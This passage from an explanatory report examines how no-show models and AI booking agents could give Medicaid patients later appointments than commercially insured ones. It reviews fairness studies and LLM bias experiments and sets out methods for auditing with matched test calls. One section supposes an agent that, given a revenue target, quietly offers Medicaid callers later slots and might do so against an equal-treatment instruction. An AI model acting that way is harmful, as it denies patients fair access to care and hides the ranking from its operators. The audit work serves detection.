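Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments. About 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% were Black, according to Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc*. The researchers analyzed the problem mathematically, then tested the usual scheduling method and several alternatives on simulated and real data.

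With the usual method, Black patients in the data waited about 30% longer than other patients. Healthcare Brew reports this as "up to 30%" and says the clinic used the algorithm. The study's abstract attributes the waits to "state-of-the-art scheduling systems", so the figure may come from schedules the researchers computed rather than measured waits. Either way, it refers to time in the waiting room, not days until the appointment.

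Samorani and colleagues' preferred correction changes what the optimizer minimizes and keeps the prediction model the same. Their race-aware objective counts the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, instead of the waiting time of all patients. A race-unaware version counts the waiting time of the individuals expected to wait longest. Shanklin and colleagues compare both objectives with two changes to the predictions.

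| Change to the system | Remaining racial gap in waiting time | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same attendance estimate | None | 14% |
| Predict without socio-economic features | 10% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | Not statistically significant | 1% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |

Removing features such as zip code and employment status left a 10% gap because a patient's record of missed visits also correlates with race. The race-aware objective did better on both measures, presumably because many schedules were almost equally good for the clinic and nothing in the original objective favored the fair ones. These figures depend on one clinic's patients, and a clinic with a smaller racial difference in attendance would have a smaller gap to remove.

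### Insurance in no-show models

The study's finding concerns race, not insurance. Insurance does not appear as a predictor in its abstract or in Shanklin and colleagues' account of it. They give zip code, marital status and employment status as examples of socio-economic features, but don't present these as a complete list, so the model may or may not have included insurance.

Epic, which supplies UCSF Health's patient-record software, offered it another no-show model for overbooking that did include payer information. UCSF Health built its own version without the sensitive features, which HealthLeaders lists as ethnicity, religion, body mass index and financial class (the billing category that records who pays). This is the closest documented case of a vendor default that could have produced an insurance gap. It didn't produce one at UCSF Health, which decided against using the predictions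 for booking. Murray said Epic had since improved its model.

Other health systems do overbook using Epic's predictions. Ardent Health, which runs 30 hospitals in six states, has done so since August 2023, according to *Mirror mirror on the wall will the patient show at all*, an article from MGMA, an association for managers of medical practices. The article describes the inputs only as "appointment history and characteristics", so it is unclear whether they still include financial class.

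Insurance would be an attractive predictor of missed visits. At family medicine clinics in Pennsylvania, the odds of a missed visit were 64% higher for Medicaid patients and 32% higher for uninsured patients than for commercially insured ones, after adjustment for age, ethnicity and other factors, according to *Personal, health system, and geosocial disparities in appointment nonadherence*. If 15% of commercial patients missed a visit, about 22% of comparable Medicaid patients would. *No-Show Rates in a Cardiology Clinic During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports unadjusted rates from a hospital that treats many low-income patients. Medicaid patients there missed 33.5% of visits, and Blue Cross patients missed 18.9%.

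A model that uses insurance directly would give different scores to two new patients who differed only in insurance. One of them could then get a double-booked slot, possibly on an earlier date, because double-booking lets the clinic offer times that are already taken. A model without insurance as an input would treat those two patients the same, but it could still make Medicaid patients wait longer as a group because more of them have missed visits. Test callers with no history at the clinic would not reveal that effect.

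A clinic could apply Samorani and colleagues' correction to insurance by minimizing the waiting time of whichever payer group it expects to wait longest. Harris, one of the researchers, said in an interview on Virginia Commonwealth University's *Overbooked and Overlooked* page that clinics can check their policies against any demographic or socio-economic factor. It is unknown whether correcting for insurance would reduce scheduling efficiency as little as correcting for race did.

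### Why no one can locate the source

When a default causes a gap between patients with different insurance, the parties may be unable to tell who set the default. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) study this problem in hiring software in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, and expect it to arise in healthcare too. Their main example is fictional, and they review literature and regulations without measuring any deployed system, so the paper can help explain how responsibility gets lost but can't show how often this happens.

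In the example, an employer licenses résumé-screening software from a vendor. The software contains a matching model from another company, which the vendor buys eighteen months into the contract. The version in use differs from the one the fairness documents describe. The employer sets its filtering thresholds on the vendor's advice and accepts a summary of tests on separate components. Nobody tests the whole system. Eventually a recruiter notices that the system is disproportionately rejecting candidates from certain groups.

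The vendor blames the employer's thresholds, and the employer blames the weights in the vendor's model. Neither can see the design choices that the model maker made before the acquisition, and the model maker says its responsibility passed to the vendor. The pattern may predate the acquisition, come from the new model, or result from the model and the thresholds together. Telling these apart would require old versions of the model and a record of past settings, but Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors may not keep the versions and employers may not log the settings. The vendor refuses a wider audit, citing trade secrets. Even if the cause were known, fixing the problem would require changes from all three parties, which have no process for coordinating them.

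The failed coverage checks described earlier could lead to the same dispute. The agent's vendor set the five-second limit, the eligibility company relies on a slow Medicaid connection, and the clinic takes a day to return calls. Each could test its own part and find nothing that favors commercially insured callers. A longer limit, a faster connection or an immediate callback would each close the gap, so no one party is the sole cause.

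Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all the parties cooperated. Their example doesn't show this, because the parties in it withhold information from one another. If they cooperated, an auditor could restore the old model or change one threshold at a time and check whether the pattern persisted. The paper itself recommends testing components separately and together. Its argument is much stronger for the usual situation, in which trade secrets and missing logs prevent such tests.

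### Whether accepting a default is a choice

One can argue that a health system has chosen any default it leaves in place, because it bought the software, could have asked about the settings, and keeps any extra income they bring in. On this view, the only difference between a vendor default and a configured rule is who entered the setting.

Customers can examine a default and refuse it, as UCSF Health did. Its own model used appointment features such as time of day, and the patient's past no-shows, and Murray said it performed about as well as Epic's. Staff used the predictions only to help patients attend, with reminders, phone calls and rides. A pilot in 12 departments reduced no-shows by 9% on average. But UCSF Health has a data science team that vets commercial tools, which an orthopedic practice with 18 physicians probably lacks. Larger institutions can overlook the issue too. *Equity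 and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), an interview study, found limited engagement with equity among centers that were setting up oversight of predictive software.

Ardent Health chose to double-book likely no-shows. MGMA advises health systems that do the same to get doctors' consent and a pledge to see both patients if both arrive. But MGMA calls Epic's model "a black-box algorithm". If insurance turned out to raise a patient's no-show score, Ardent would have chosen the overbooking but not necessarily that effect.

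Accepting a default therefore counts as choosing it only when the customer knows what the default does and can change it. A clinic that never asked may have been careless, and it may share liability with its vendor, but its managers did not decide to create the gap. If a monthly report later shows them that Medicaid callers fill the callback list, and they decide to keep the five-second limit, the limit becomes their own rule.

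## Insurance differences produced by the language model

A clinic with no insurance rules and harmless vendor defaults could still have an insurance gap, because the language model may respond differently depending on the caller's insurance. This learned behavior can occur only if the caller's plan is in the model's context and the software leaves the model some choice in what it offers or how it talks to the caller.

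A search of preprints in November 2026 found no experiment that tested a booking agent with callers who differed only in their insurance. The closest evidence comes from experiments on models that wrote treatment plans, ranked cases or made coverage decisions, and most of those varied income, race or sex instead of insurance.

### How a model could learn to react to insurance

American writing about Medicaid contains many accounts of clinics that refuse it and patients who wait months, probably including some of the secret-shopper studies described earlier. A model trained on this text may be more likely to follow the word "Medicaid" with a warning about limited availability, even when the calendar has open appointments. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. This can weaken such associations, but *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*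 (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can also add the raters' own biases.

The model is less likely to have learned the rules of any particular clinic. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about emergency triage, in which staff sort patients by urgency. Triage protocols differ between hospitals, and nurses often learn them on the job, so few of them appear in public text. Scheduling binders like the one in Palm Beach are presumably also rare in public text. A model would then handle calls using a general impression of American clinics, which could be wrong for the clinic that uses it.

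A vendor can teach the model local practice with examples of past decisions. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a model with no examples matched the triage nurses' urgency level for 57% of patients in one set of hospital records. With 40 similar past cases in its prompt, the match rose to 68%. An agent trained on a clinic's old booking calls might learn the schedulers' habits along with their skill. If the schedulers had kept Medicaid patients off a surgeon's Monday list, the agent could continue the practice even though nobody had written it down as a rule, and a search of the settings for "Medicaid" would find nothing.

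A model might also treat Medicaid as a sign of low income and infer that the caller will probably miss the visit. It would then be applying a group average to a person about whom it has almost no information. A no-show optimizer at least calculates this probability as a number that someone can inspect, whereas a language model's inference may be visible only in what the agent offers.

### Tone and persistence

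Two callers offered the same first date from the same calendar can still have unequal chances of getting an appointment if the agent searches more times for one of them. In a hypothetical example, neither caller can make the date offered, and each further search has a 40% chance of finding a time that suits. If the agent searches up to three times for the commercially insured caller, she has a 78% chance of getting an appointment during the call. If it searches once for the Medicaid caller and then suggests that she phone back next week, her chance is 40%.

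Tone could have a similar effect. An agent might tell one caller "I can get you in on Tuesday" and warn another that coverage problems could delay her visit. Both statements may be true, but the second caller is more likely to give up. In *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that medical accuracy is not enough if a model's plans differ between patients in tone, how specific the referral is, or how much they help with access and costs. Their audit of seven commercial models varied the child's name and location details, but not insurance.

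### An experiment that varied insurance

In their Chinese evaluation, Liu, Zheng and colleagues varied whether patients had health insurance, along with their sex, ethnicity, education and income. They used 19 cases written for medical training, about half from emergency departments and half from outpatient clinics. Each of the five facts had two possible values, so every case had 32 versions. They ran each version 25 times on each of three models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, which gave 45,600 responses containing diagnoses and next steps.

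The models recommended sending the patient to another facility 4.5 percentage points more often when the patient had no insurance. The difference was 1.1 points for ethnic minorities and 0.8 points for people with low incomes. The insurance difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 19 cases. Every combination of income and insurance appeared equally often, so the stated income can't explain the result.

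Most of the difference came from Qwen. If all of it did, Qwen's own difference would be about 13.5 points and the other two models would have none. A clinic that switched its agent to a different language model might therefore create or remove an insurance gap without changing any setting.

Insurance had less effect on other recommendations. It had no significant effect on whether the models recommended advanced imaging, and it changed the ranking of the correct main diagnosis in only two of the 19 cases. In a separate test, however, the models rated uninsured patients as having less healthy relationships. Being uninsured is hardly evidence of that, so the models may associate being uninsured with negative traits in general.

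Liu and colleagues interpret the extra referrals as potential refusals of care. They suggest that the models reflect the economics of Chinese hospitals, which risk not being paid when they treat uninsured patients. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and some referrals may have been attempts to find the patient cheaper treatment.

This is one of the published results closest to booking, because a recommendation to go elsewhere resembles an agent's advice to try another clinic. But the models worked from written cases and had no calendar. The study also compared insured and uninsured patients in China, while a Medicaid caller in the United States has insurance that pays less. The result shows that insurance status alone can change what some models recommend, but it can't be used to estimate the size of an American insurance gap.

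### Experiments on income and social status

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a much larger experiment on emergency cases by Omar and colleagues (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 cases in 32 versions each, changing the patient's social description but not the clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients with high incomes than for those with middle or low incomes. They also more often directed patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often.

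Published summaries of the study describe results for income, race, housing and sexual orientation but none for insurance, so the study is better evidence about income than about insurance. It also suggests that learned bias does not always lead to less care. For example, a model that treated Medicaid as a sign of hardship might rate the caller's problem as more urgent and offer an earlier visit. The models in the study chose what care a patient needed but did not assign appointments, so their task was quite different from booking. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the researchers next planned to simulate multistep clinical conversations, which would be closer to a phone call.

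Later models also respond to income. In *FairMedQA* (2025), which tested models on medical questions, changing a patient from high to low income significantly altered the answers of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max. The p-values were all below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the change.

In the preprint *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tested six models that were at the frontier late that year on two epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment. They wrote a version of each case with an affluent patient and another with a marginalized patient, and submitted every version ten times to each model. In the diagnosis case, the affluent patient was a male banker from Texas, and the marginalized patient was an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes.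 The models gave the correct diagnosis 58% of the time for him and 13% for her. In the treatment case, they were right 63% of the time for the affluent patient and 38% for the marginalized patient.

The experiment can't show which detail mattered, because it used only two cases and the patients differed in sex, origin, hygiene and employment all at once. A caller who states a Medicaid plan gives the model a much weaker signal than these descriptions did. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the correct treatment every time for both patients, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time for the affluent patient but only 20% of the time for the other.

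Bhansali and colleagues then added an instruction to disregard irrelevant facts. The average gap shrank from 45 to 27 percentage points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment. Gemini 3 Pro went from never diagnosing the marginalized patient correctly to always doing so. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the same patient fell from 30% to zero, while its accuracy on the banker stayed at 100%. A learned response can therefore depend on the system prompt as well as on training, and an instruction that removes the bias from one model may increase it in another.

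### The prior authorization study

Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, tested GPT-4o on prior authorization, an insurer's approval of care in advance. The model played a medical review officer at an insurance company with limited resources. It had to approve one of two ways to rebuild a patient's tongue after cancer surgery, either a free flap, which uses tissue from the forearm, or a simpler skin graft. The flap usually restores speech and swallowing better but costs more. The medical facts were the same for every patient.

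The study examined an insurance decision and varied the patient's age, sex, race, zip code, socioeconomic status and substance use over 19,900 runs, but it did not vary the patient's insurance. Among 30-year-old men, GPT-4o approved the flap for 73% of Asian patients, 60% of white patients and 30% of Black patients. Among 55-year-olds, it approved the flap for 16% of heavy drinkers and 43% of people who didn't drink, smoke or use drugs.

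Wu and colleagues report that patients of high socioeconomic status got the flap more often, but their table shows the opposite in three of the four racial groups. Among white patients, for example, the approval rate was 24% for those of high status and 39% for those of low status. Patients from the five high-income zip codes had a higher average approval rate than those from the five low-income ones (44% versus 36%), but the highest rate, 64%, was for a low-income zip code in Los Angeles. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model would disfavor callers whose insurance suggests a low income.

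Its follow-up test may be more relevant to scheduling. When Wu and colleagues added details of the tumor and stated that the flap was expected to work better, GPT-4o approved it for 98% to 100% of patients in every combination of race and status. The added information left the model little to decide. An agent choosing among three equally suitable slots has much more freedom than one instructed to offer the earliest, so learned bias is more likely to appear in the first agent.

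Substance use was the exception, as the model approved the flap for only 60% of people who used illicit drugs, even with the added details. In the original runs, its explanations for choosing the graft for these patients had often cited doubts that they would keep up with complex care after surgery. Such explanations may not give the real cause, but the results suggest that a model's low estimate of a patient's reliability can outweigh clear medical information. A booking agent that associated Medicaid with missed visits could show the same pattern.

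### Tests of agents

Researchers have only begun to measure such effects in agents that take actions. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* reports that CareConnect, the research booking agent described earlier, completed 91.8% of its tasks. This overall rate would not show whether the agent succeeded less often for callers on one type of plan.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test that can vary the facts given to clinical agents, including insurance. The agent makes a series of decisions about a patient, including urgency, referral and time until follow-up, so an early difference can affect later decisions. They tried the insurance labels only in a pilot that ran each version once, and they do not claim to estimate bias from it. Their agent sometimes changed its decision even when the case stayed the same, so a single run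 per version could not isolate the effect of insurance on an individual case.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only a name that signaled race and gender. Over 7,909 decisions, the few consistent differences were small and all in hiring, where names typical of white men got the lowest scores. The epilepsy experiment found large gaps, but a slight cue in an otherwise neutral profile may have little effect, and the group it disadvantages may not be the expected one.

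A caller's first name should not affect which slot she gets, but her insurance plan determines which doctors she can see, so a developer can't simply train an agent to ignore the plan. The agent has to use it to check eligibility and then disregard it when choosing among the remaining slots. None of these experiments tested whether a model can do that reliably.

Morla and colleagues also let their models request one more piece of information before deciding, and recorded whether they did. A scheduling test could use the same measure. It would detect an agent that asked Medicaid callers two extra questions before each search, even if every caller who stayed on the line got the same appointment date.

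### A revenue target without an insurance rule

Suppose a clinic's system prompt instructs the agent to keep the schedule full and "give priority to high-value appointments", without naming any payer. The model's context includes each caller's plan from the eligibility check, and the model has learned in training to associate commercial insurance with higher payments. The agent offers a commercially insured caller Monday at 9:00 but a Medicaid caller Thursday afternoon, keeping Monday open for a visit that would pay more. Another model might take "high-value" to mean new patients or possible surgery, and offer both callers Monday.

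A language model can act on a vague request like the Mayo chief executive's without the exact rule a rules engine would need. It applies the request one call at a time, so the clinic may never have a written figure to review.

The resulting gap depends on both the instruction and the model's interpretation of it, so changing either could remove the gap. It is not purely a configured rule, because nobody at the clinic decided to rank patients by insurance. It is not purely model bias either, because the same model might treat both callers alike without the target, and ranking them by payment is a reasonable way to pursue that target.

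One can argue that the clinic is still responsible, because its managers asked for more revenue and gave the agent access to information about which patients' insurance pays more. They should have expected it to use that information to raise revenue, as a receptionist with the same instruction might well do. This argument is strong if the clinic wrote the target and knew that the model had access to insurance information, but weaker if the phrase came with the vendor's template and the managers took it to mean filling canceled slots. Ranking by insurance is also much easier to foresee if the target is "raise revenue per visit" than if it is "reduce empty slots", which a clinic can do with patients on any plan.

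Ranking by insurance would be more serious if the system prompt also told the agent to treat all callers equally, because the model would then be breaking an instruction to meet its target rather than interpreting a vague target. The prior authorization study offers limited evidence on whether a model would do this. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o to give an unbiased answer, but its approvals still differed by race. In some cases, it described the graft as "more cost-effective for the insurance company", so its assigned role may have led it to consider the insurer's finances. But the model had no revenue target, and the researchers didn't run the same cases with it in a neutral role, so the effect of the role is unknown.

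A related design has models set the priorities themselves. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), separate models play the patient, the doctor and the clinic's operations staff. Each scores the importance of criteria such as patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. The study examines whether these scores are reliable enough to serve as the weights in a scheduling formula, like the one used for overbooking. It does not examine whether the scores match the preferences of real patients or staff.

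Those three criteria don't include income. If a clinic added expected payment to the list, a model in the role of operations staff might give it a high weight, and conventional software would then apply that weight to every patient. The resulting gap would seem to come from a fixed formula, although a language model had chosen the weight. Unlike the agent in the earlier example, this system would leave a weight that someone could check.

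### Where the insurance appears in the prompt

The effect of a caller's insurance may also depend on where it appears in the model's input. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) placed facts about a user either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with 50 descriptions covering race, religion, politics, health and other traits, but not insurance.

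In one experiment, the models described each of the 50 groups to each kind of user, and a separate program scored how negative the descriptions were. For each group, Neumann and colleagues took the difference between the highest and lowest scores across users, then averaged these differences. The average was larger for five of the six models when the user's identity was in the system prompt. The increase was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.335), smaller for GPT-4o (0.127) and practically zero for GPT-4o mini.

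The other experiment was closer to scheduling. The models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, including some about access to healthcare. Neumann and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts how many pairs of cases two rankings put in the same order:

*τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs*

Four cases form six pairs. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and swapping two neighboring cases reverses one pair, which lowers τ to (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Gemini 1.5 Pro made such a swap in an organ transplant scenario. It ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message said the user was Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt said so. In the second version, it also answered in an imitation of Black American speech. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, rankings moved further from the baseline when the identity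 was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

Position may not fully explain the difference, because the wording also differed. The user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt gave the identity and then told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction encourages a different answer and could account for much of the difference. Some of the changes in ranking may also be random. Neumann and colleagues set the models to their least random setting, but Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one commercially hosted model still gave contradictory answers at that setting.

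The experiment also described the person asking, not the four cases being ranked. A caller to a clinic is both the person asking and the patient whose appointment the agent must choose, so her insurance could affect how the agent talks to her and how it ranks her claim to a slot.

A patient's insurance plan can reach a booking agent in several ways. When a new patient says "I have Medicaid", the plan appears in the user's message. For a returning patient, the vendor's software might copy the plan from her record into the system prompt before the call begins. An eligibility check returns the plan in a tool result, a position Neumann and colleagues did not test. A model might treat a plan in the system prompt as something it should act on, because operators put their instructions there. Two patients with the same plan could then get different appointment offers because one had been to the clinic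 before.

The model may respond differently to a patient's plan depending on whether the plan appears in the system prompt or the user's message, though this has not been tested for insurance. When a tester poses as a new patient and states a plan aloud, the plan reaches the model through the user's message and perhaps an eligibility check. Test calls could therefore show no gap between plans even if some returning patients, whose plans are already in the system prompt, get later dates because of their insurance.

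The clinic may not be able to see the whole prompt. Neumann and colleagues explain that the model's developer, the vendor and the customer can each add instructions without seeing what the others wrote. A clinic might find only a harmless line in its own part, such as "adapt your answers to the patient's circumstances", while the vendor's part supplies the patient's insurance plan. Neither line contains a preference for any payer, but together they could lead the model to offer a Medicaid patient a later date.

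## Measuring the gap with matched test calls

Anyone who suspects an insurance gap has to establish that it exists before looking for its cause. The usual method is to place matched test calls, which are planned to be identical except for the stated insurance, like those of the two callers with knee pain. This is a black-box audit, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't need the clinic's or vendor's cooperation.

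The researchers who phoned clinics in Cook County used the same basic design with human schedulers. An AI scheduling agent may respond differently to two identical calls, so the auditor also has to separate the effect of insurance from the agent's ordinary inconsistency.

### Choosing plans and doctors

The test calls should use plans that the clinic says it accepts, since a refusal might otherwise reflect only a missing contract. Insurers' directories are a poor guide to which plans a clinic accepts. TechTarget's *OIG* describes a review by the federal health department's Office of Inspector General of how three large insurers listed maternity providers in their Medicaid plans. Overall, 9% of the listed providers were outside the network, and at one insurer, Centene, 22% were. Centene's directories also left out 35% of its in-network maternity providers.

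It is safer to ask the clinic's billing office, a few weeks before the calls, which plans each doctor accepts, and to keep the written answer. Both test plans should cover the same doctors at the same sites. The auditor should ask only about contracts, not about openings for new patients, because the audit should detect clinics that have a contract with a Medicaid plan but turn away every new member.

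### Scripts, symptoms and voices

The National Health Law Program, or NHeLP (2024), advises surveyors to write a script that anticipates questions. For the knee-pain call, the script might say that the pain began three weeks ago, that there was no injury, and that the caller has no referral and can come on any day to any site. A caller with preferences might turn down the slots that would show a difference. Every caller should also ask once, in the same words, whether there is anything earlier. Otherwise, a more persistent tester could get an earlier date.

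The symptom should be routine, so that the agent doesn't send the caller to an emergency department. Two or three symptoms are better than one, because a gap may appear with only some of them. In the national study of gynecology offices, Medicaid callers waited longer for only one of the four conditions tested.

If a call drops or the agent misunderstands, the caller should repeat the same words. Bellibatlu and colleagues learned this in the pilot of their test for clinical agents. When a model declined one of their requests, they sent it again with an added explanation but didn't add it to the versions they were comparing. This made two apparent effects of the patient's description unusable.

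Each voice should state each plan equally often. Recorded speech keeps the delivery constant, but someone still has to answer unexpected questions. The two callers in a pair also need different names, birth dates and phone numbers, or the software may match the second call to a record created by the first. The auditor should rotate these details between the plans, because names can signal race and area codes can signal income. Noting which plan the agent repeats back helps catch errors such as mistaking "Medicaid" for "Medicare".

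Coverage checks are harder to deal with because an invented member number will fail them. AWS's call flow runs the check before offering any dates, so both callers might end up on a callback list, and the auditor would learn nothing about how the agent treats real members. Callers can say they don't have their cards at hand, but this works only if the agent will continue without a number. If it won't, the auditor needs volunteers who are enrolled in the two plans. No two volunteers are identical, so the audit should use several for each plan, similar in age, sex and neighborhood.

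### Timing and test bookings

The two calls in a pair should be minutes apart, because the calendar keeps changing. If the commercial caller is offered Tuesday, another patient takes that slot an hour later, and the Medicaid caller then phones and is offered Thursday, the two-day difference isn't due to insurance. But the calls shouldn't overlap, since the software may hold a slot while the first caller decides.

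Ordinary waiting-time surveys can follow a different schedule. The *Appointment Wait Time Guidance* from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) allows surveyors of exchange plans to try the same provider twice in a day if the attempts fall in different parts of the day. That schedule helps them reach an office that didn't answer in the morning, but it would suit matched calls poorly.

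A coin toss should decide which plan's caller phones first. If the commercial caller always went first, every slot that disappeared between the calls would make Medicaid access look worse. With random order, these losses fall equally on both plans over many pairs, so they add noise without biasing the comparison.

A test caller who accepts an appointment also changes the calendar for the next caller. In the earlier example of a clinic with ten weekly slots, two of them open to Medicaid, two Medicaid test bookings would reach the cap. A third Medicaid caller would then hear that there were no openings because the audit had filled them. Test callers therefore need to cancel any booking at once, which also returns the slot to real patients.

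Even an immediate cancellation may not restore the calendar, because waitlist software can offer the slot to another patient within seconds. It is better to decline most offers before the agent books them. The auditor can count any offer the caller could have accepted as a booking, and complete a few bookings to check that offers become appointments.

Pairs should also cover different calendar conditions, since the effect of the ten-slot cap depended on which slots were already taken. An auditor who made all the calls on one quiet Monday could miss the rule. Spreading the pairs over several weeks, and over busy and slow hours, better shows what callers usually get.

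### What to record

The auditor should record more than the date, since an agent can treat callers differently in other ways.

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Booked | Whether the agent offered a slot that the caller could accept |
| Days offered | Days from the call to the first date offered, and to any earlier date offered on request |
| Site | Location and doctor, with the distance from the caller's stated address |
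| Transfer to a person | When the agent transferred the call, and what the person then offered |
| Call abandoned | Who ended the call, after how many minutes and questions |

Callers need a fixed rule for giving up, such as hanging up after ten minutes on hold, because a tester who waits longer could otherwise make one plan look better. CMS's guidance also has a separate code for callers told to use an online scheduling system or patient portal. Calls in which a phone agent texts a booking link need the same code, since the caller has received neither an appointment nor a refusal.

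Differences in days make sense only for pairs in which both callers got a date, so the auditor should report refusals alongside them.

The auditor should choose one main outcome before the first call. Testing five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, gives about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

### How often an agent contradicts itself

The instability floor is how often an agent's decision changes when the same case is repeated unchanged. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it in their September 2026 paper using FairMedAgent, their test software for clinical agents. Their agent worked through sixteen invented patients one at a time, ordering tests and receiving fixed results.

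The researchers ran each of sixteen cases ten times with identical wording and scored six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit or refer the patient. Each case's ten runs form 45 pairs, which gave 4,320 comparisons across all cases and decisions. The paired runs disagreed in 374 of these, or 8.7%. This figure is uncertain because there were so few cases, and its 95% confidence interval is 5.6% to 11.7%.

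The agent gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. Disagreement was lowest, at 2.2%, for sending a patient to intensive care and highest, at 17.9%, for advising caution with controlled drugs. The model had no criteria for when to advise caution, so it may have interpreted the question differently from run to run. A booking agent told to offer the earliest slot might likewise be more consistent than one told to offer a suitable slot.

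The floor also varied by model, from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models from five vendors, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of the range. For referral, probably the decision closest to booking, two models never gave conflicting answers, while another did in 44% of comparisons. The models ran at their default settings, which differed, so the settings may explain some of this variation.

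A less random setting makes a model's answers more consistent, but not always enough. When Bellibatlu and colleagues set four locally run models to their least random setting, three gave consistent answers. The commercially hosted model mentioned earlier still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority decision of five runs reduced the main model's floor by 39%. Neither remedy would suit a phone audit, because a real patient gets one answer at whatever setting the vendor uses.

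The study measured clinical decisions, not booking, and Bellibatlu and colleagues did not claim that any group of patients fared worse. Their agent had no calendar, and the floor for a deployed scheduling agent is unknown. In a phone audit, the measured floor would also include variation from speech-recognition errors and calendar changes between calls.

Their pilot shows why an auditor needs this measurement. When they described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, 6 of 24 decisions differed from those in the reference version, but 5 of 24 also differed when they repeated the reference description unchanged. Without the repeat, the six changes might have looked like a finding. The reworded request affected both counts, so neither is a reliable estimate, but comparing them was enough to prevent a false conclusion.

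### What the floor does to a comparison

Disagreement between callers with different plans has an exact relation to the floor. Let *p* be the chance that the agent books a commercial caller and *q* the chance that it books an otherwise identical Medicaid caller. The two calls disagree if the agent books only the commercial caller or only the Medicaid caller. If chance affects each call independently, the expected disagreement is:

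*D = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq*

Two commercial callers disagree with each other if the agent books one and not the other, which has a probability of *2p(1 − p)*. This is the commercial floor. The Medicaid floor is *2q(1 − q)*, and the average of the two floors is:

*average floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²*

Subtracting this average from *D* leaves *p² − 2pq + q²*, which is *(p − q)²*. Therefore:

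*expected disagreement = average of the two floors + (difference in booking probability)²*

Suppose the agent books 90% of commercial callers and 60% of Medicaid callers. The commercial floor is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the Medicaid floor is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so their average is 0.33. The difference of 0.3 adds its square, 0.09, for a total of 0.42. In 100 pairs, the expected results are:

| | Medicaid caller booked | Medicaid caller not booked |
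|---|---|---|
| **Commercial caller booked** | 54 | 36 |
| **Commercial caller not booked** | 6 | 4 |

The 36 and the 6 make up the 42 pairs that disagree. Most of that disagreement would occur even without a gap, because a 30-percentage-point difference in the chance of a booking adds only nine disagreeing pairs in 100. A 10-point difference would add one.

An auditor who measures only one floor can also reach the wrong conclusion. In this example, the disagreement between plans (0.42) is lower than the disagreement among Medicaid callers (0.48), so an auditor who repeated only the Medicaid calls might conclude that the agent treats the two plans alike. To measure both floors, the auditor must add some pairs in which both callers state the commercial plan and some in which both state the Medicaid plan.

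### Testing the direction of the gap

The number of disagreements alone can't establish a gap. An agent that booked 70% of callers regardless of plan would also produce about 42 disagreements in 100 pairs, but about 21 would favor each plan, whereas the disagreements in the example split 36 to 6.

McNemar's test uses this split and ignores the pairs in which both callers got the same result. It treats each remaining pair as a fair coin toss, since a disagreement is equally likely to favor either plan if insurance makes no difference. In that case, 42 pairs would split 36 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 3 times in a million. With this split, the auditor could be confident that the agent favors commercial callers, though not about why. This test of the overall direction doesn't require repeated calls or an estimate of the floor.

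The test needs at least six disagreements to reach the usual 5% threshold. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either plan, five would all favor the same one 6.25% of the time, and six would do so about 3% of the time. The same method works for dates. If the commercial caller gets an earlier date in 18 pairs, the Medicaid caller does in 5, and the rest are ties, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

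The test can miss a gap that changes direction from case to case. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 2,000 audits of 300 cases each. When the patient's description raised the chance of a decision by 10 points in every case, the test detected the effect in 94% of the audits. When the description raised the chance in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected a difference in only 5%. An agent that favored commercial callers with knee pain and Medicaid callers with back pain could also pass, so the auditor should also report results for each symptom.

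### How many pairs to call

The number of pairs depends mainly on the smallest gap that the auditor wants to be able to detect. A standard approximation, with *g* for the difference in booking probability, is:

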